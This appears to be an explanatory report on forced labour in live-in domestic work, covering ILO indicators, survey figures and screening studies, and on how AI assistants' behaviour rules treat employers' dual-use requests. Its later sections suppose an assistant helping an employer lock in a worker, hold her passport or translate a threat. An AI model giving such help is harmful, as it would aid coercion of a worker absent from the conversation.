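# How AI assistants should handle employers' requests to control live-in domestic workers

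## Live-in domestic work and how it becomes forced labour

A live-in domestic worker is paid to clean, cook or care for people in a private household and lives there. Many of these workers are women who have migrated for the job. Their employers are mostly families with small children, a frail parent or long working hours. Some of these families now ask AI assistants household questions. These assistants are systems built on a language model that answer requests and may act through tools. For example, an employer might write, "Our new nanny arrives on Sunday. The agency told us to keep her passport in our safe. How do I explain this to her?"

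The sender may be nervous about losing an important document, may have believed the agent's claim that this is normal, and may want to be polite about it. Or the sender may want to stop the nanny from leaving and be looking for wording that will keep her from objecting. There is no way to tell which from the message. The request is dual-use, meaning an answer could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and the harmful purpose is serious because of the position the nanny will be in once she has moved in.

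### One household for job, bed and visa

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN labour agency, put the number of domestic workers at nearly 76 million in 2023. Chee calls this figure inexact in *On the Future of Domestic and Caring Labour* because good national data are hard to get. Only some of these workers live with their employers. For those who do, the employer also provides housing and meals, so a worker who loses her job can lose her housing the same day. This dependence makes ordinary requests delicate. Kyun Par, a worker from Myanmar employed in Thailand, told a panel covered by the news site Ova (2023) that she used to study her employers' faces before asking for a day off, and did not go in if they were watching a sad film. She got a day off about once every three months.

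Working hours are also often unclear. The ILO's *Intertwined* (2016), a survey of 1,200 employers of live-in migrant workers in Lebanon with 29 longer interviews, found that about one employer in ten could not say how many hours their worker worked on an average day. Many employers assigned tasks instead of setting hours, and the tasks ran from breakfast until after dinner, with breaks in between.

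A migrant worker is often also tied to her employer by her visa. Under an employer-tied visa, the household sponsors her and is named on her permit, and she may stay in the country only while she works for that household. If she leaves, she loses her right to be in the country unless the law gives her time or a right to find another employer, and countries differ a good deal on this. Lebanon uses kafala, Arabic for sponsorship, a set of customary practices under which the worker cannot end the relationship on her own. *Acknowledged but Forgotten* (2022), a study of sexual violence against migrant domestic workers there, reports that those who leave without permission risk losing their residency and then being detained or deported. The authorities reportedly made exceptions only for extreme abuse, which the worker had to prove. An employer can therefore bring about a worker's deportation by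 reporting that she has left, even if the employer never threatened it.

Debt can also keep a worker from leaving. According to *Migrant domestic workers in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand earn below minimum wage* (Tan, 2023), workers in Singapore had paid more than three months' wages in migration costs, using savings, loans from relatives and friends, and salary deductions. A worker who leaves in the second month may therefore return home poorer than she was before she migrated.

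### Forced labour, trafficking and coercive control

This dependence is not in itself forced labour. Article 2 of the ILO Forced Labour Convention of 1930 (No. 29) defines forced labour as work "exacted from any person under the menace of any penalty" and for which that person has not volunteered. Work therefore meets the definition only if the worker has not given free and informed consent to it and is under threat of a penalty if she refuses or leaves.

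Ova gives the ILO's examples for both parts of the definition, involuntary work and penalty. Signs of involuntary work include being unable to quit, having to stay longer than agreed, and having to work overtime without pay. Signs of a penalty include threats of violence, dismissal or deportation, confiscated identity documents and a locked door. A badly paid nanny who is free to quit may be the victim of a labour-law breach, but she is not in forced labour. Keeping a worker's passport in a safe is a sign of a penalty, but does not by itself show that her work is involuntary. The ILO's eleven indicators are observable signs of possible forced labour that help an outsider judge from partial evidence like this.

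Coercion stops a worker from refusing or leaving a job, and it need not involve violence. The International Domestic Workers Federation notes that women in forced labour are much more likely than men to be in domestic work and to be coerced through unpaid wages and abuse of their vulnerability.

Trafficking is related to forced labour but defined differently. The UN's 2000 trafficking protocol defines it as an act (recruiting, transporting, transferring, harbouring or receiving a person), carried out by certain means (such as force, deception or the abuse of a position of vulnerability), for the purpose of exploitation, which includes forced labour. For a child, the act and the purpose are enough. Trafficking doesn't have to involve a border crossing or a criminal gang, since a household that takes a worker in may itself be "receiving" or "harbouring" her. Forced labour can also arise without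 any trafficking in the recruitment, as when a family hires a worker honestly but starts locking her in during the third month.

Coercive control describes the pattern inside the house, where surveillance, isolation, deprivation and threats together take away a person's freedom to act. The idea is most familiar from domestic abuse, where each act may look petty but the harm accumulates. The British guidance *Controlling or coercive behaviour in an intimate or family relationship* lists isolating people, depriving them of independence and regulating their daily behaviour, all of which a live-in employer is unusually well placed to do.

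The criminal offence of that name does not cover most employers, however. Section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015, as it stood in June 2026, applies in England and Wales to repeated or continuous controlling behaviour that has a serious effect on the victim, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The two people must be "personally connected", which means present or former spouses, civil partners, fiancés or intimate partners, people who share a parental relationship to a child, or relatives. Living in the same house or having an employment relationship does not count. A husband who takes his wife's phone, tracks her movements and keeps her indoors may commit the offence. If he does the same to the nanny, prosecutors have to use other laws, chiefly the Modern Slavery Act 2015, which makes forced labour and servitude crimes whoever commits them. Some controlling conduct that falls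 short of forced labour could therefore lead to a section 76 charge against a partner but not against an employer.

### The Domestic Workers Convention

The ILO's Domestic Workers Convention (No. 189), adopted in June 2011, requires states to give domestic workers the rights other workers have. Under Article 9, as summarised in the ILO's Lebanon study, domestic workers may keep their own travel and identity documents, and those who live in need not stay in the house or with the family during their rest days or leave.

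A convention binds only the states that ratify it. UNHCR's table *ILO Convention C189* lists Argentina as a party since 2014 and Antigua and Barbuda since 2021. The Global Fairness Initiative's *Fairness Quarterly Quiz* (2026) names Angola and Côte d'Ivoire as the countries that ratified in 2025. The United Kingdom was among the Commonwealth states that had not ratified when Scoop's *Unions Build Pressure To Adopt Convention For Domestic Workers* (2021) appeared. It still had not done so by the end of 2025, and neither had Singapore, Saudi Arabia, the United States or China, on which Hong Kong's position depends. An assistant advising a family in any of these places cannot base its answer on Article 9, though national law may impose the same rule.

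The treaty has still had some influence. By 2021 the share of domestic workers covered by labour law had risen by 15 percentage points, according to Daily FT's *Decent work for domestic workers can't wait* (2026). Progress among governments has been less evident since then. States, employers and workers met in Montevideo in November 2026 to mark the treaty's fifteenth anniversary but failed to agree on a proposed roadmap, according to the International Domestic Workers Federation's *15 Years After C189* (2026).

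### How common forced labour is

*Skilled to care, forced to work*, an ILO study published in June 2023, provides the most useful measurement of forced labour in live-in work. Researchers surveyed 1,201 migrant domestic workers and 610 employers in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand between July and September 2022. They counted a worker as in forced labour when her answers showed both involuntary work and the threat of a penalty. By this definition, 29 per cent of the workers surveyed in Malaysia were in forced labour, compared with 7 per cent in Singapore and 4 per cent in Thailand.

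Regular immigration status gave workers little protection. *UN: 30% of foreign domestic workers in Malaysia face exploitative conditions* (BenarNews, 2023) quotes the study as finding that 27 per cent of surveyed workers with regular status were in forced labour. The study attributed the problem to weak labour law and enforcement, poor orientation on arrival, and permits that tie workers to their employer.

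The survey averaged about 400 workers per country. If the sample was split evenly, 7 per cent is about 28 people and 4 per cent about 16, so the gap between Singapore and Thailand could be largely chance, while Malaysia's figure is far outside that range. The answers are self-reported, and the women whom employers confine most tightly are the hardest to interview, which would push the figures down. Tan scales the Singapore result up to more than 17,000 workers, an estimate that is reliable only if the sample is representative.

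Singapore's Ministry of Manpower replied that in its own 2021 study, over 99 per cent of migrant domestic workers were satisfied with working and living in Singapore. The two studies measured different things, since a worker can be happy with her wage and recommend Singapore to others but still be unable to quit. She may also be careful about what she tells the ministry that issues her permit.

The fieldwork is now four years old. The newer ILO figures that the International Domestic Workers Federation cites from Montevideo cover conditions more broadly and do not update the forced-labour rates. They describe a poorly protected workforce: 83.1 per cent of domestic workers are in informal employment, they earn on average 53.3 per cent of other employees' monthly wages, and 35.2 per cent work at least 49 hours a week.

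### Why employers reach for control

When ILO interviewers in Lebanon asked employers why they restrict workers, the employers repeatedly mentioned money. Just over half had paid a recruitment fee of between $1,000 and $2,000, and about three in ten had paid more. Most paid monthly wages below $300, so the fee could equal most of a year's pay. If the worker left in the first three months, the agency owed the household a free replacement, but after that the household bore the loss. Families who hired directly were also supposed to deposit a $1,000 bond with a government bank to cover the worker's flight home, though fewer than half did.

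For a household, this is a large sum to lose if the worker leaves, and employers said that the state did nothing to protect it, so many protected it themselves. Of those surveyed, 94.3 per cent held the worker's passport, and four in five of these said that she could not have it back on request. The survey also found that 22.5 per cent locked her in at least sometimes, probably an underestimate since people do not like to admit it. Among households that gave the worker no key, nearly half locked her in during her first year, against about a fifth after five years, which is consistent with employers locking in workers they did not yet trust because they had money at risk. Two in five employers who had hired through an agency paid the worker's first three months' salary to the agency instead of to her, which shifted part of the recruitment cost on to her.

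Employers also feared theft, or that the worker would let strange men into the house while they were out. A quarter wrongly believed they were legally responsible for any crime she committed. Many had hired her to look after a child or an elderly parent, which made quarrels riskier. One mother in Beirut took a worker back to the agency after a dispute and begged the agent not to hit her, but he did. The mother then refused to take her home, afraid that the worker would take out her resentment on the children.

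Some employers plainly wanted power over their workers. Nearly 70 per cent of employers opposed letting the worker attend an organisation meeting, and one gave no days out because she thought workers who meet "corrupt each other". Another accused a worker who had run away of stealing a passport that was the worker's own. But a third said she kept the worker's passport with her children's and would hand it over if the worker wanted to leave.

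Ignorance of the rules only partly explains this. Half of the employers thought that the standard contract let them hold the worker's passport, and some had heard this from their agent, as in the message about the nanny. In households without a spare key, 56 per cent of employers who thought that kafala permitted locking the worker in did so, against 37 per cent of those who knew that it did not. Knowing the rule made hardly any difference with passports. About 90 per cent of the employers who knew that the contract gave them no right to hold the passport kept it anyway. Accurate information is worth giving, but it will not do much alone where a practice is normal among the neighbours. The study suggests insurance against the worker leaving early, which would address employers' financial worry without restricting the worker's freedom. Its data predate Lebanon's financial collapse of 2019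 and come from three urban areas, so the percentages should not be applied to Singapore or London, though the employers' motives are more likely to apply there.

In Iraq, for instance, the lawyer Sara Al-Bahrani told Shafaq News, in *African domestic workers* (2025), that hiring a caregiver let her continue her career after years of looking after her disabled mother. Employers like her also consult one another online. For *Obedient and for sale* (2025), Ahmed S.M. read more than 500 posts in an Iraqi Facebook group with over 10,000 members who hire domestic workers, and found that routine advice quickly gave way to suspicion and control. Members wrote of withholding wages, limiting phone access and threatening deportation. One said that she had kept a Nigerian worker's passport for six months and offered to sell the woman for $4,000. The posts were mostly anonymous and a single journalist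 chose which to report, so they show what members felt able to write, but not how often such treatment happens. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks companies' human-rights conduct, put the allegations to Meta, Facebook's owner, and published its response.

An anxious newcomer to that group would find ordinary and abusive questions in the same feed, answered by the same people. An assistant receives both too, usually one at a time and without the comments. There are four main kinds of request: to hold a worker's passport or papers; to deduct, delay or withhold her wages; to watch and record her; and to restrict her movement, her contact with other people or her ability to leave the job.

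## How forced-labour indicators turn signs into a judgement

The eleven indicators that help outsiders recognise forced labour come from a 2012 ILO booklet, *ILO Indicators of Forced Labour*. The agency wrote it for people who may meet victims through their work, such as police officers, labour inspectors, trade unionists and charity staff.

| Indicator | What the ILO counts under it |
|---|---|
| Abuse of vulnerability | The employer exploits a worker's weak position, for example her poor grasp of the language or her need for housing, to impose long hours or withhold pay |
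| Deception | The job, pay, housing or immigration status differs from what the recruiter or employer promised |
| Restriction of movement | The worker cannot freely enter and leave the workplace, beyond reasonable limits |
| Isolation | The employer keeps her behind closed doors or takes her phone, so that she cannot reach her family or seek help |
| Physical and sexual violence | Someone harms the worker, her family or people close to her |
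| Intimidation and threats | The employer threatens to report her to immigration, stop her wages or put her out, or constantly insults her |
| Retention of identity documents | She cannot get her papers on demand and feels she cannot leave without risking their loss |
| Withholding of wages | The employer deliberately and systematically holds back pay to make her stay |
| Debt bondage | She works to pay off a debt that the employer or recruiter makes hard to clear |
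| Abusive working and living conditions | Work or housing is degrading, dangerous or without privacy, to a degree no one would freely accept |
| Excessive overtime | She works more overtime than the law allows, under threat or in order to reach the minimum wage |

The ILO sets no score or minimum number of indicators. One may be enough in some cases, while others need several that support the same conclusion. In one of the booklet's examples, from Lebanon, a 31-year-old Ethiopian woman told her employer that she wanted to leave, and the employer threatened to tell the police she had no papers unless she paid $600. A single sign can be enough here because the exchange shows both that the worker wanted to leave and what was stopping her.

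In a case from France, a labour inspector described a Chinese maid who worked 365 days a year and knew no French beyond "good morning" and "good evening". Her lack of French would not be enough to indicate forced labour on its own, because many migrants speak little of the local language and are in no danger. Combined with unbroken work and isolation, however, it left her dependent on the household for everything.

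The indicators also differ in weight. The ILO treats violence as a very strong sign of forced labour, because no employer may use it as discipline, and not being free to come and go as a strong one. Late wages do not automatically imply forced labour. Terrible conditions do not prove it either, since people sometimes accept them because they have no other work, but they are a reason to check whether something is stopping the worker from leaving. Threats have to be judged from the worker's point of view, taking into account her age, beliefs and social position, because a threat that a lawyer would know is empty can still stop her from leaving if she believes it.

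Some of the ILO's guidance is awkward to apply to private homes. Its examples of reasonable limits on movement are safety rules at a hazardous site and asking a supervisor before going to a medical appointment. Both examples suit workers who go home at the end of the day. A live-in worker is already at home, so a rule that would be ordinary during a shift restricts her private life once the shift is over.

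The ILO's 2025 revision of the booklet kept the eleven indicators but changed their explanations, according to *The ILO's 2025 Forced Labour Indicator Update*, a note from the supply-chain auditing company Intertek. Abuse of vulnerability now expressly covers migrant status, irregular residency and the conduct of recruiters. Deception now extends beyond recruitment to later contract changes, unclear terms and language barriers. The new text links unfair deductions, falsified pay records and rising recruitment fees to forced labour, and counts penalties for refusing extra hours under the overtime indicator. Bad conditions now matter most where the worker cannot realistically leave.

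Intertek writes for companies, but several of these changes closely match live-in work. The passages on movement, isolation and documents now take more account of employer-provided housing. If a family adds a second household's cleaning to a nanny's duties in her third month, that fits the revised idea of deception better than the old one.

### The two-part statistical test

The booklet helps someone decide whether to look further. Survey researchers need a stricter rule, because they have to count each person as either in forced labour or not. The International Conference of Labour Statisticians, which sets the standards for labour statistics, endorsed the first guidelines for doing so in October 2018. The ILO's *Hard to see, harder to count* (2024), a handbook for people who design such surveys, turns them into a decision tree for adults:

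1. Did the person work during the period the survey covers? This can be as short as a week or as long as several years.
2. Was the work involuntary, meaning that she had not given free and informed consent to it? If not, it was not forced labour.
3. Was there coercion, meaning that something compelled her to do the work or prevented her from refusing or leaving it? If not, it was not forced labour. If so, it was.

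Involuntary work and coercion must occur at the same time at some point in the period. Either can arise at recruitment, during the job or when the worker tries to leave. Coercion can also be indirect, through threats to her family or through what she sees happen to a colleague. The type of work and the legal form of the relationship make no difference, so the test still applies if a household calls its nanny a guest, a cousin or a self-employed helper. The decision tree does not cover children, for whom the statisticians drew up a separate framework that researchers have so far applied only in part.

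Suppose Ana, a live-in carer, agreed to look after an elderly widow six days a week. After two months the widow's son, who employs her, adds night duty and the cleaning of his own flat, and cancels her day off. Ana tells him she wants to leave. He answers that she may go whenever she likes and that he will pay her what he owes. She stays another month because she needs the income while she looks for a new job. She worked during the period and had not consented to the extra duties, but her employer did nothing to hold her there. Under the tree, this was not forced labour, though the son may well have broken her contract and the law on working time.

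In another version of the case, only his reply is different. He says that if Ana leaves, he will keep the two months' wages he owes her. She stays and does the same month's work, but the work is now coerced as well as involuntary, so the tree classifies it as forced labour.

A visitor to the flat would have seen no difference between the two versions. The ILO likewise says that forced labour is not "visible" to survey researchers through observation alone, and that they need information about consent and coercion. Even a list of bad conditions shows only that work is possibly involuntary, so interviewers may have to ask further questions to find out whether the worker agreed to those conditions.

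The tree does not classify a worker as being in forced labour if she is content with her job and does not want to leave, even if her employer would stop her from going. She may move into the category when she changes her mind, without the employer doing anything new. This is sensible for a survey, which has to count what has happened, but less useful to someone deciding whether a household's rules are safe.

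The statistical standards have no legal force. The ILO warns that no fixed list of indicators of involuntary work and coercion is valid everywhere, and expects researchers to choose theirs after a preliminary study and talks with local people. Different facts can satisfy the same two-part rule in different countries.

### Grading the signs

An earlier project tried to settle how much each sign should count. Police forces and researchers in different countries were interpreting terms in the UN's trafficking protocol, such as "coercion" and "abuse of a position of vulnerability", differently. The ILO and the European Commission therefore ran a Delphi survey, in which a panel of experts works towards agreement over successive rounds. The ILO's *Operational indicators of trafficking in human beings* (2009) describes two electronic rounds, in which the experts proposed indicators in April 2008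 and rated them in July. The experts came from all 27 countries then in the European Union and included police officers, judges, labour inspectors, academics, trade unionists and charity staff.

The result for adults trafficked for their labour was 67 indicators, each graded strong, medium or weak, in six groups called dimensions. Three dimensions concern recruitment (deception, coercion and abuse of vulnerability). The other three concern the job itself: exploitation, coercion at the destination, and abuse of vulnerability there. An assessor takes each dimension separately and marks it as present if the case shows at least one of these combinations:

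- two strong indicators
- one strong indicator with one medium or weak one
- three medium indicators
- two medium indicators with one weak one

A sign's rating can depend on when it appears. The experts rated confiscation of documents as medium during recruitment and strong once the worker is in the job. They rated withheld wages and threats to report her to the authorities as medium. So if an employer confiscates a nanny's passport and threatens to report her, the dimension of coercion at the destination counts as present. If he leaves her the passport but withholds her wages and makes the same threat, one more indicator is needed.

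These combinations can give odd results. Violence is a strong indicator, but one strong indicator is never enough, so an employer who beats a worker and does nothing else on the list does not meet the threshold for coercion, while one who takes her passport and threatens to tell her family something shameful does. The 2012 booklet handles the violent employer better, because under it a single sign can be enough. The grading is more useful as a record of how seriously experienced people take each sign than as a formula to apply to one household.

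The assessor then combines the six dimensions. In the second half of 2008, researchers in Moldova tried this on a large scale by adding questions for returned migrants to the national labour force survey. They classed migrants as successful if they had experienced no deception, exploitation or coercion, and as exploited if they had experienced exploitation alone. A third category covered migrants who had experienced both deception and exploitation. Only those who reported deception, exploitation and coercion counted as victims of trafficking for forced labour. None of the four categories fits a worker whom a family hired honestly but later kept in the job with threats, although she would easily meet the statisticians' definition of forced labour.

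### How well screening questions identify victims

Agreement among experts does not show that the signs work. *Improving Human Trafficking Victim Identification* (Simich, Goyen and colleagues, 2014) describes how the Vera Institute of Justice, an American research organisation, tested a set of screening questions with 11 organisations that help victims in California, Colorado, New York, Texas and Washington. Their staff, mostly lawyers and social workers, interviewed 180 clients whom they considered possible victims. They judged 96 to be trafficking victims, 58 for labour and 38 for sex. The other 84 were victims of other wrongs, such as domestic violence or labour exploitation short of trafficking. The researchers also applied the questions to 53 existing case files.

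Of the questions tested, 71 per cent predicted labour trafficking. The best predictors were whether the work differed from what the person had been promised, whether she had gone without expected pay, whether someone at work had made her feel scared or unsafe, whether anyone there had harmed or threatened her, and whether she had ever felt unable to leave. Several other questions correspond closely to what employers ask assistants about:

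| Question to the worker, shortened | Trafficking victims who said yes | Others who said yes | Odds ratio for labour trafficking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt unable to leave the place where she worked or lived? | 75.0% | 15.0% | 48.5 |
| Did anyone take her money for transport, food or rent? | 60.6% | 11.0% | 5.9 |
| Did anyone threaten to report her to the authorities? | 52.1% | 12.5% | 5.6 |
| Did anyone take and keep her identification? | 48.9% | 11.3% | 7.8 |
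| Did anyone stop her contacting family, friends or others? | 40.0% | 11.3% | 5.5 |
| Were there locks that prevented her from leaving? | 29.5% | 4.9% | 2.0 (not significant) |
| Does she live where she works? | 25.3% | 8.5% | 12.3 |

The percentages cover victims of both sex and labour trafficking. The odds ratio shows how many times higher the odds of being a labour-trafficking victim were for people who answered yes, after adjusting for demographic differences. The ratios are rough because there were only 58 labour-trafficking victims, so small differences between ratios mean little.

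Of the questions in the table, the worker's own sense that she could not leave was by far the best predictor of labour trafficking. The other four of the five best predictors had somewhat higher odds ratios, from 56.2 for harm or threats at work to 75.3 for work that differed from what the person had been promised. About half of the trafficking victims still had their identification, and seven in ten had never been locked in where they lived or worked. When Simich and colleagues asked people why they had felt unable to leave, 53.6 per cent said they had been threatened and were afraid, while 15.5 per cent described physical barriers and constant surveillance. An inspector who looks mainly for locked doors and missing passports will therefore overlook many victims.

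A shortened version of the tool, with 16 questions, classified 91.1 per cent of people correctly for labour trafficking, including 94 per cent of the victims. The full version, with 31 questions, classified everyone correctly, largely because a statistical model with 31 variables can fit 180 people almost exactly and the researchers tested it on the same people they had used to build it. The tool may also be less suited to domestic workers, most of whom are women. For labour trafficking, the short version's predictions correlated less strongly with the interviewers' own ratings for women (0.69) than for men (0.84), and the researchers thought it might have more trouble detecting female victims.

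The sample limits what anyone can conclude about ordinary households, because more than half of the people in it were trafficking victims and most of the rest had suffered some other crime. It had no comparison group of nannies with decent employers, so the 11.3 per cent of non-victims who had lost their identification cannot show how common that is in normal employment. A later study in American emergency departments is better designed in this respect. Its researchers took candidate questions from the Vera tool, chose patients at random by time of arrival, and compared their answers with an assessment lasting 30 to 60 minutes. They developed their own tool in five New York departments and tested it in a sixth, in Fort Worth, Texas. Emergency patients still differ greatly from live-in workers, some of whom cannot get to a hospital without their employer.

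### Objections to indicator lists

Critics of indicator lists argue that many commonly used signs rest on little evidence. The 2009 grades came from expert opinion. The Vera study only partly answers the objection, because it relied on the lawyers and social workers who did the interviews to judge who was a victim, and they had been trained to look for much the same signs as the questions cover. Two Vera researchers who separately reviewed half of the cases came close to the same ratings. The study shows that a short questionnaire can reproduce an experienced caseworker's conclusion, which is valuable to an agency with few experienced staff, but it does not show that the caseworkers were right.

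Critics also complain that the lists describe poverty and migration as much as crime. Among the 2009 indicators of abuse of vulnerability at the destination are "economic reasons", "family situation" and "difficulty to live in an unknown area". All three are rated medium, and three medium indicators are enough to mark the dimension as present, so a careless assessor could do so for almost any migrant nanny. Defenders can reply that this is only one dimension of six. The ILO also says that a vulnerable position does not in itself lead to forced labour, and that the employer has to take advantage of it. Vera's results give the critics some support. Language difficulties had kept 48.9 per cent of trafficking victims from seeking help, but also 42.5 per cent of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

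The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) notes that its member states define trafficking differently and use different indicators, which makes it harder to compare how many victims each one finds. A single list would solve that problem but fit some places badly, so the 2024 handbook fixes the two-part rule and lets local researchers choose the indicators. That seems the right compromise for statistics, but it gives less help to someone who needs an answer about one family today.

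A list of indicators is also useless unless someone looks for them. The OSCE sees a possible lack of effort by the authorities when victims have to approach them first. This matters especially in domestic work, where there may be no colleague to notice that something is wrong.

### When the observer is an AI assistant

All of these tools are designed for people who can speak to the worker or at least see her. An OSCE checklist covers whether the worker avoids eye contact, seems to tell a rehearsed story, or lets someone else speak for her and assert control. An assistant answering an employer can't observe her behaviour. The employer always speaks for her in these conversations, so a sign that would alarm an inspector gives the assistant no information. The assistant also can't ask her whether she feels able to leave, one of the most informative questions in the Vera study, or judge a threat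 from her point of view. The employer may not know how she feels either, since a family that has never refused a carer's request to leave can sincerely believe she is happy when she is afraid to ask.

Employers tell an assistant things they would be unlikely to tell an inspector. Several of the ILO's indicators depend on the employer's purpose, which is normally the hardest part to establish. Delayed pay, for example, points to forced labour when the employer delays it to make the worker stay. An inspector has to infer that purpose from payslips and interviews, but an employer may simply write to an assistant, "Can I hold back her first three months' pay so she doesn't run away?" Another may ask whether he can pay on the fifth of the month instead of the first because his own salary arrives late. Both employers are asking about late wages, but only the first states the purpose that the indicator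 describes.

An employer can have that purpose without malice. The first employer may want to stop the worker from leaving simply because he is afraid of losing the agency's fee. An assistant can take that fear seriously and still recognise that the delay is meant to keep her there.

Employers' messages can also contain facts about the worker's situation. "She keeps asking to go home" bears on whether the work is voluntary. "She wants her passport back and I've said no" shows that she cannot get her papers on demand. Such remarks are second-hand and may be slanted, but people often disclose practices they regard as normal, as the employers in Lebanon did with passports. Silence about reasons is much weaker evidence. An employer who doesn't say why they want a camera may have an innocent reason that seemed too obvious to mention, or may have learnt not to give the real reason.

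Inspectors and survey interviewers ask about work that has already happened, while many employers consult an assistant before the work begins. The nanny who arrives on Sunday has not yet worked for the family, so the decision tree stops at its first question. The indicators are more useful here as a description of what the family should avoid setting up. Based on the ILO's wording about passports, the family can settle before she arrives whether she can take hers out of the safe at any time without asking, and whether she could leave the job with it.

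## What assistants are told and trained to do with dual-use requests

Two kinds of company document help determine how an assistant replies to an employer's request. A behaviour document describes how a model should act, and the developer uses it in training. A usage policy sets rules for the people and businesses that use the model, and gives the developer grounds to suspend those who break them. The two do not always match, so an employer can break a usage policy by asking a question that the model answers in full.

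Developers around the world have begun to publish documents describing how their AI models should behave, though Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, found little independent guidance on how to write one. Two of the most detailed are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action, while Anthropic puts more emphasis on character and virtue.

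### OpenAI's rules on illicit requests

Every instruction in the Model Spec has a level of authority. Root rules rank highest, and nobody who uses the model can override them. Next are OpenAI's system-level rules, followed by instructions from developers who build products on the model, instructions from users, and finally guidelines that context alone can override. "Do not facilitate or encourage illicit behavior" is a root rule. A maid agency that builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model can therefore have it recommend the agency's services, but cannot authorise it to help clients break the law.

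The Model Spec also has a short list of red lines for all uses of OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2025) commits to the principle that its models should never facilitate severe harms, including "human trafficking or forced labor". It also tells its models to operate within local law, but only as far as this is consistent with the red lines. On this reading, a country's tolerance of a coercive practice would not make it acceptable for the model to help with forced labour.

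These provisions come from the version of 27 October 2025, which OpenAI has since revised. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026 but mention no change to the rule on illicit behaviour. A larger rewrite followed on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz compared it with the earlier text and found the red lines unchanged, the order of authority fundamentally unchanged, and the document similar in philosophy and practice. The 2025 rules therefore probably still hold in substance, though some of the wording may have changed.

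The rule on illicit behaviour covers guidance, instructions, actionable steps and improvements to a user's existing plan. The model should therefore refuse when an employer pastes in an unlawful scheme of fines for a maid and asks only for clearer wording. It should also refuse once a user reveals an illicit purpose, even if it would have given the same information to someone else.

OpenAI illustrates this with a sphere. If a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a one-metre radius, the model should do the calculation, because mentioning a bomb is not enough reason to refuse. If the user wants the volume in order to buy enough explosives, the model should decline. OpenAI also says it is wrong for the model to decline to help with a bomb but then supply the volume "if you're just asking" about spheres.

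One employer might ask how to make the front door lock itself at eleven, and another might ask the same thing so that the maid cannot get out at night. Both need the same settings, but under OpenAI's rule the assistant should give them only to the first employer.

OpenAI's reason is that helping someone who has stated an illicit aim would implicitly endorse it. This is a weaker claim than saying that refusal prevents the harm, which would be hard to defend because the second employer can open a new conversation and leave out the maid. The rule may also teach people to hide their reasons. But it is more useful in this field than the bomb example suggests, because employers often say openly why they hold a passport or delay wages, while would-be bombers presumably know to keep quiet. A refusal may be the first sign employers get that the practice is wrong, especially if the model follows OpenAI's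 recommendation to add neutral information about the law and the possible consequences without shaming them.

### When the employer gives no reason

Most employers' messages don't state a purpose. Under the Model Spec, the model should assume the best by default in these cases. If a request is ambiguous and at least one reasonable reading is acceptable, the model should help without judging the person. A shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods should get a list, without detailed instructions, even though a thief could use it too. OpenAI accepts this risk because withholding all knowledge that could be misused would be impractical. It treats harmful uses of the answer as human misuse, which it can address under its usage policies, including by taking action against an account.

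The model must also not ask users about their intentions to decide whether to refuse. In OpenAI's example of a wrong answer to the question about the sphere, the model asks whether the user really means to build the bomb. The likely reasoning is that a person with bad intentions would lie, and everyone else would feel accused. If an assistant asked the nanny's employer "Are you trying to stop her from leaving?", it would learn very little, because the employer would say no either way.

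OpenAI does encourage non-trivial questions that improve the answer. The assistant may ask which country the family lives in, since the law depends on it. It may also ask whether the nanny wants somewhere safe to keep her passport, because a family responding to her wish needs different wording from one following the agency's advice. A question counts as improving the answer if the assistant would go on helping whatever the user replied.

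The model should assume good intentions, but it need not help with a bad method. OpenAI's example is a patient who wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model should decline to help with the signature but offer help with an appeal or with contacting the hospital's billing department. The employer who wants to hold back three months' pay for fear of losing the agency's fee is in much the same position, and the assistant can suggest the agency's replacement guarantee or insurance instead. This is probably the most useful provision in the Model Spec for household employers, because many of them are trying to solve a real problem.

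### Translating an employer's message

Employers and live-in workers often have no language in common, so translation is a natural request for a family to make. The Model Spec makes an exception that lets a model translate, summarise or correct text the user supplies, even if it would refuse to write such text itself. OpenAI reasons that the added risk is small because users already have the content and many other tools could transform it. Its example is a traveller who wants to ask in German whether cannabis is legal and where to get it.

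The exception lifts only the rules on restricted and sensitive content, such as hazardous information and private data. The model still may not fill in missing parts of the user's material or correct instructions meant for an illicit activity. Nor may it carry out a forbidden action just because someone calls it a translation.

Suppose an employer asks an assistant to translate a note into Amharic telling his maid that he will report her to the police if she leaves before her two years are up. Such a threat is a sign of forced labour, so the request falls under the rule on illicit behaviour, which the translation exception does not override. OpenAI's reason for the exception is that the user already has the text, so translating it adds little risk. That reason applies poorly here because the maid cannot read the note, and the threat cannot pressure her until she can. The added risk is small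 only in the sense that the employer could use another translator.

Refusing to translate also has drawbacks, however. A worker who receives her contract in her own language can see which terms are unfair and show it to someone who can help her. A model that refused to translate any document containing a harsh clause would leave her knowing less. It is more defensible to distinguish between a document that informs her of her position and a message written to frighten her, though a contract with a large penalty for leaving can be both.

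### What the rewrite of October 2026 added

The new Model Spec is organised around the five values of faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Most of its rules remain defaults that users and developers can change. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the purpose: models that take more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions do not explicitly address. A family's arrangements for its nanny are a fair example.

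The value of care matters most to the worker, who is absent from the conversation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected as well as doing reliable work for the user. It also includes following relevant social and professional norms, which could harm the worker if the model follows local custom. Nearly all the employers in the ILO's Lebanese survey held their worker's passport, so such a model would treat the agency's advice as normal. Employment standards for domestic workers would be a better norm, but the model would need information about them.

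Mowshowitz describes a further change in how the model should treat a request that the user might regret. It should consider how the user would respond to relevant information or a chance to think again, and raise these points where appropriate, but leave the decision to the user. OpenAI's example is an angry email. Similarly, a family might drop its plan to keep its nanny's passport after learning that she may feel trapped without it. This approach assumes that the user will bear the consequences, or at least cares about them. It is less suited to an employer who has thought carefully and still wants to keep the passport, because the freedom at stake is the nanny's, and the rules on harm must then apply instead.

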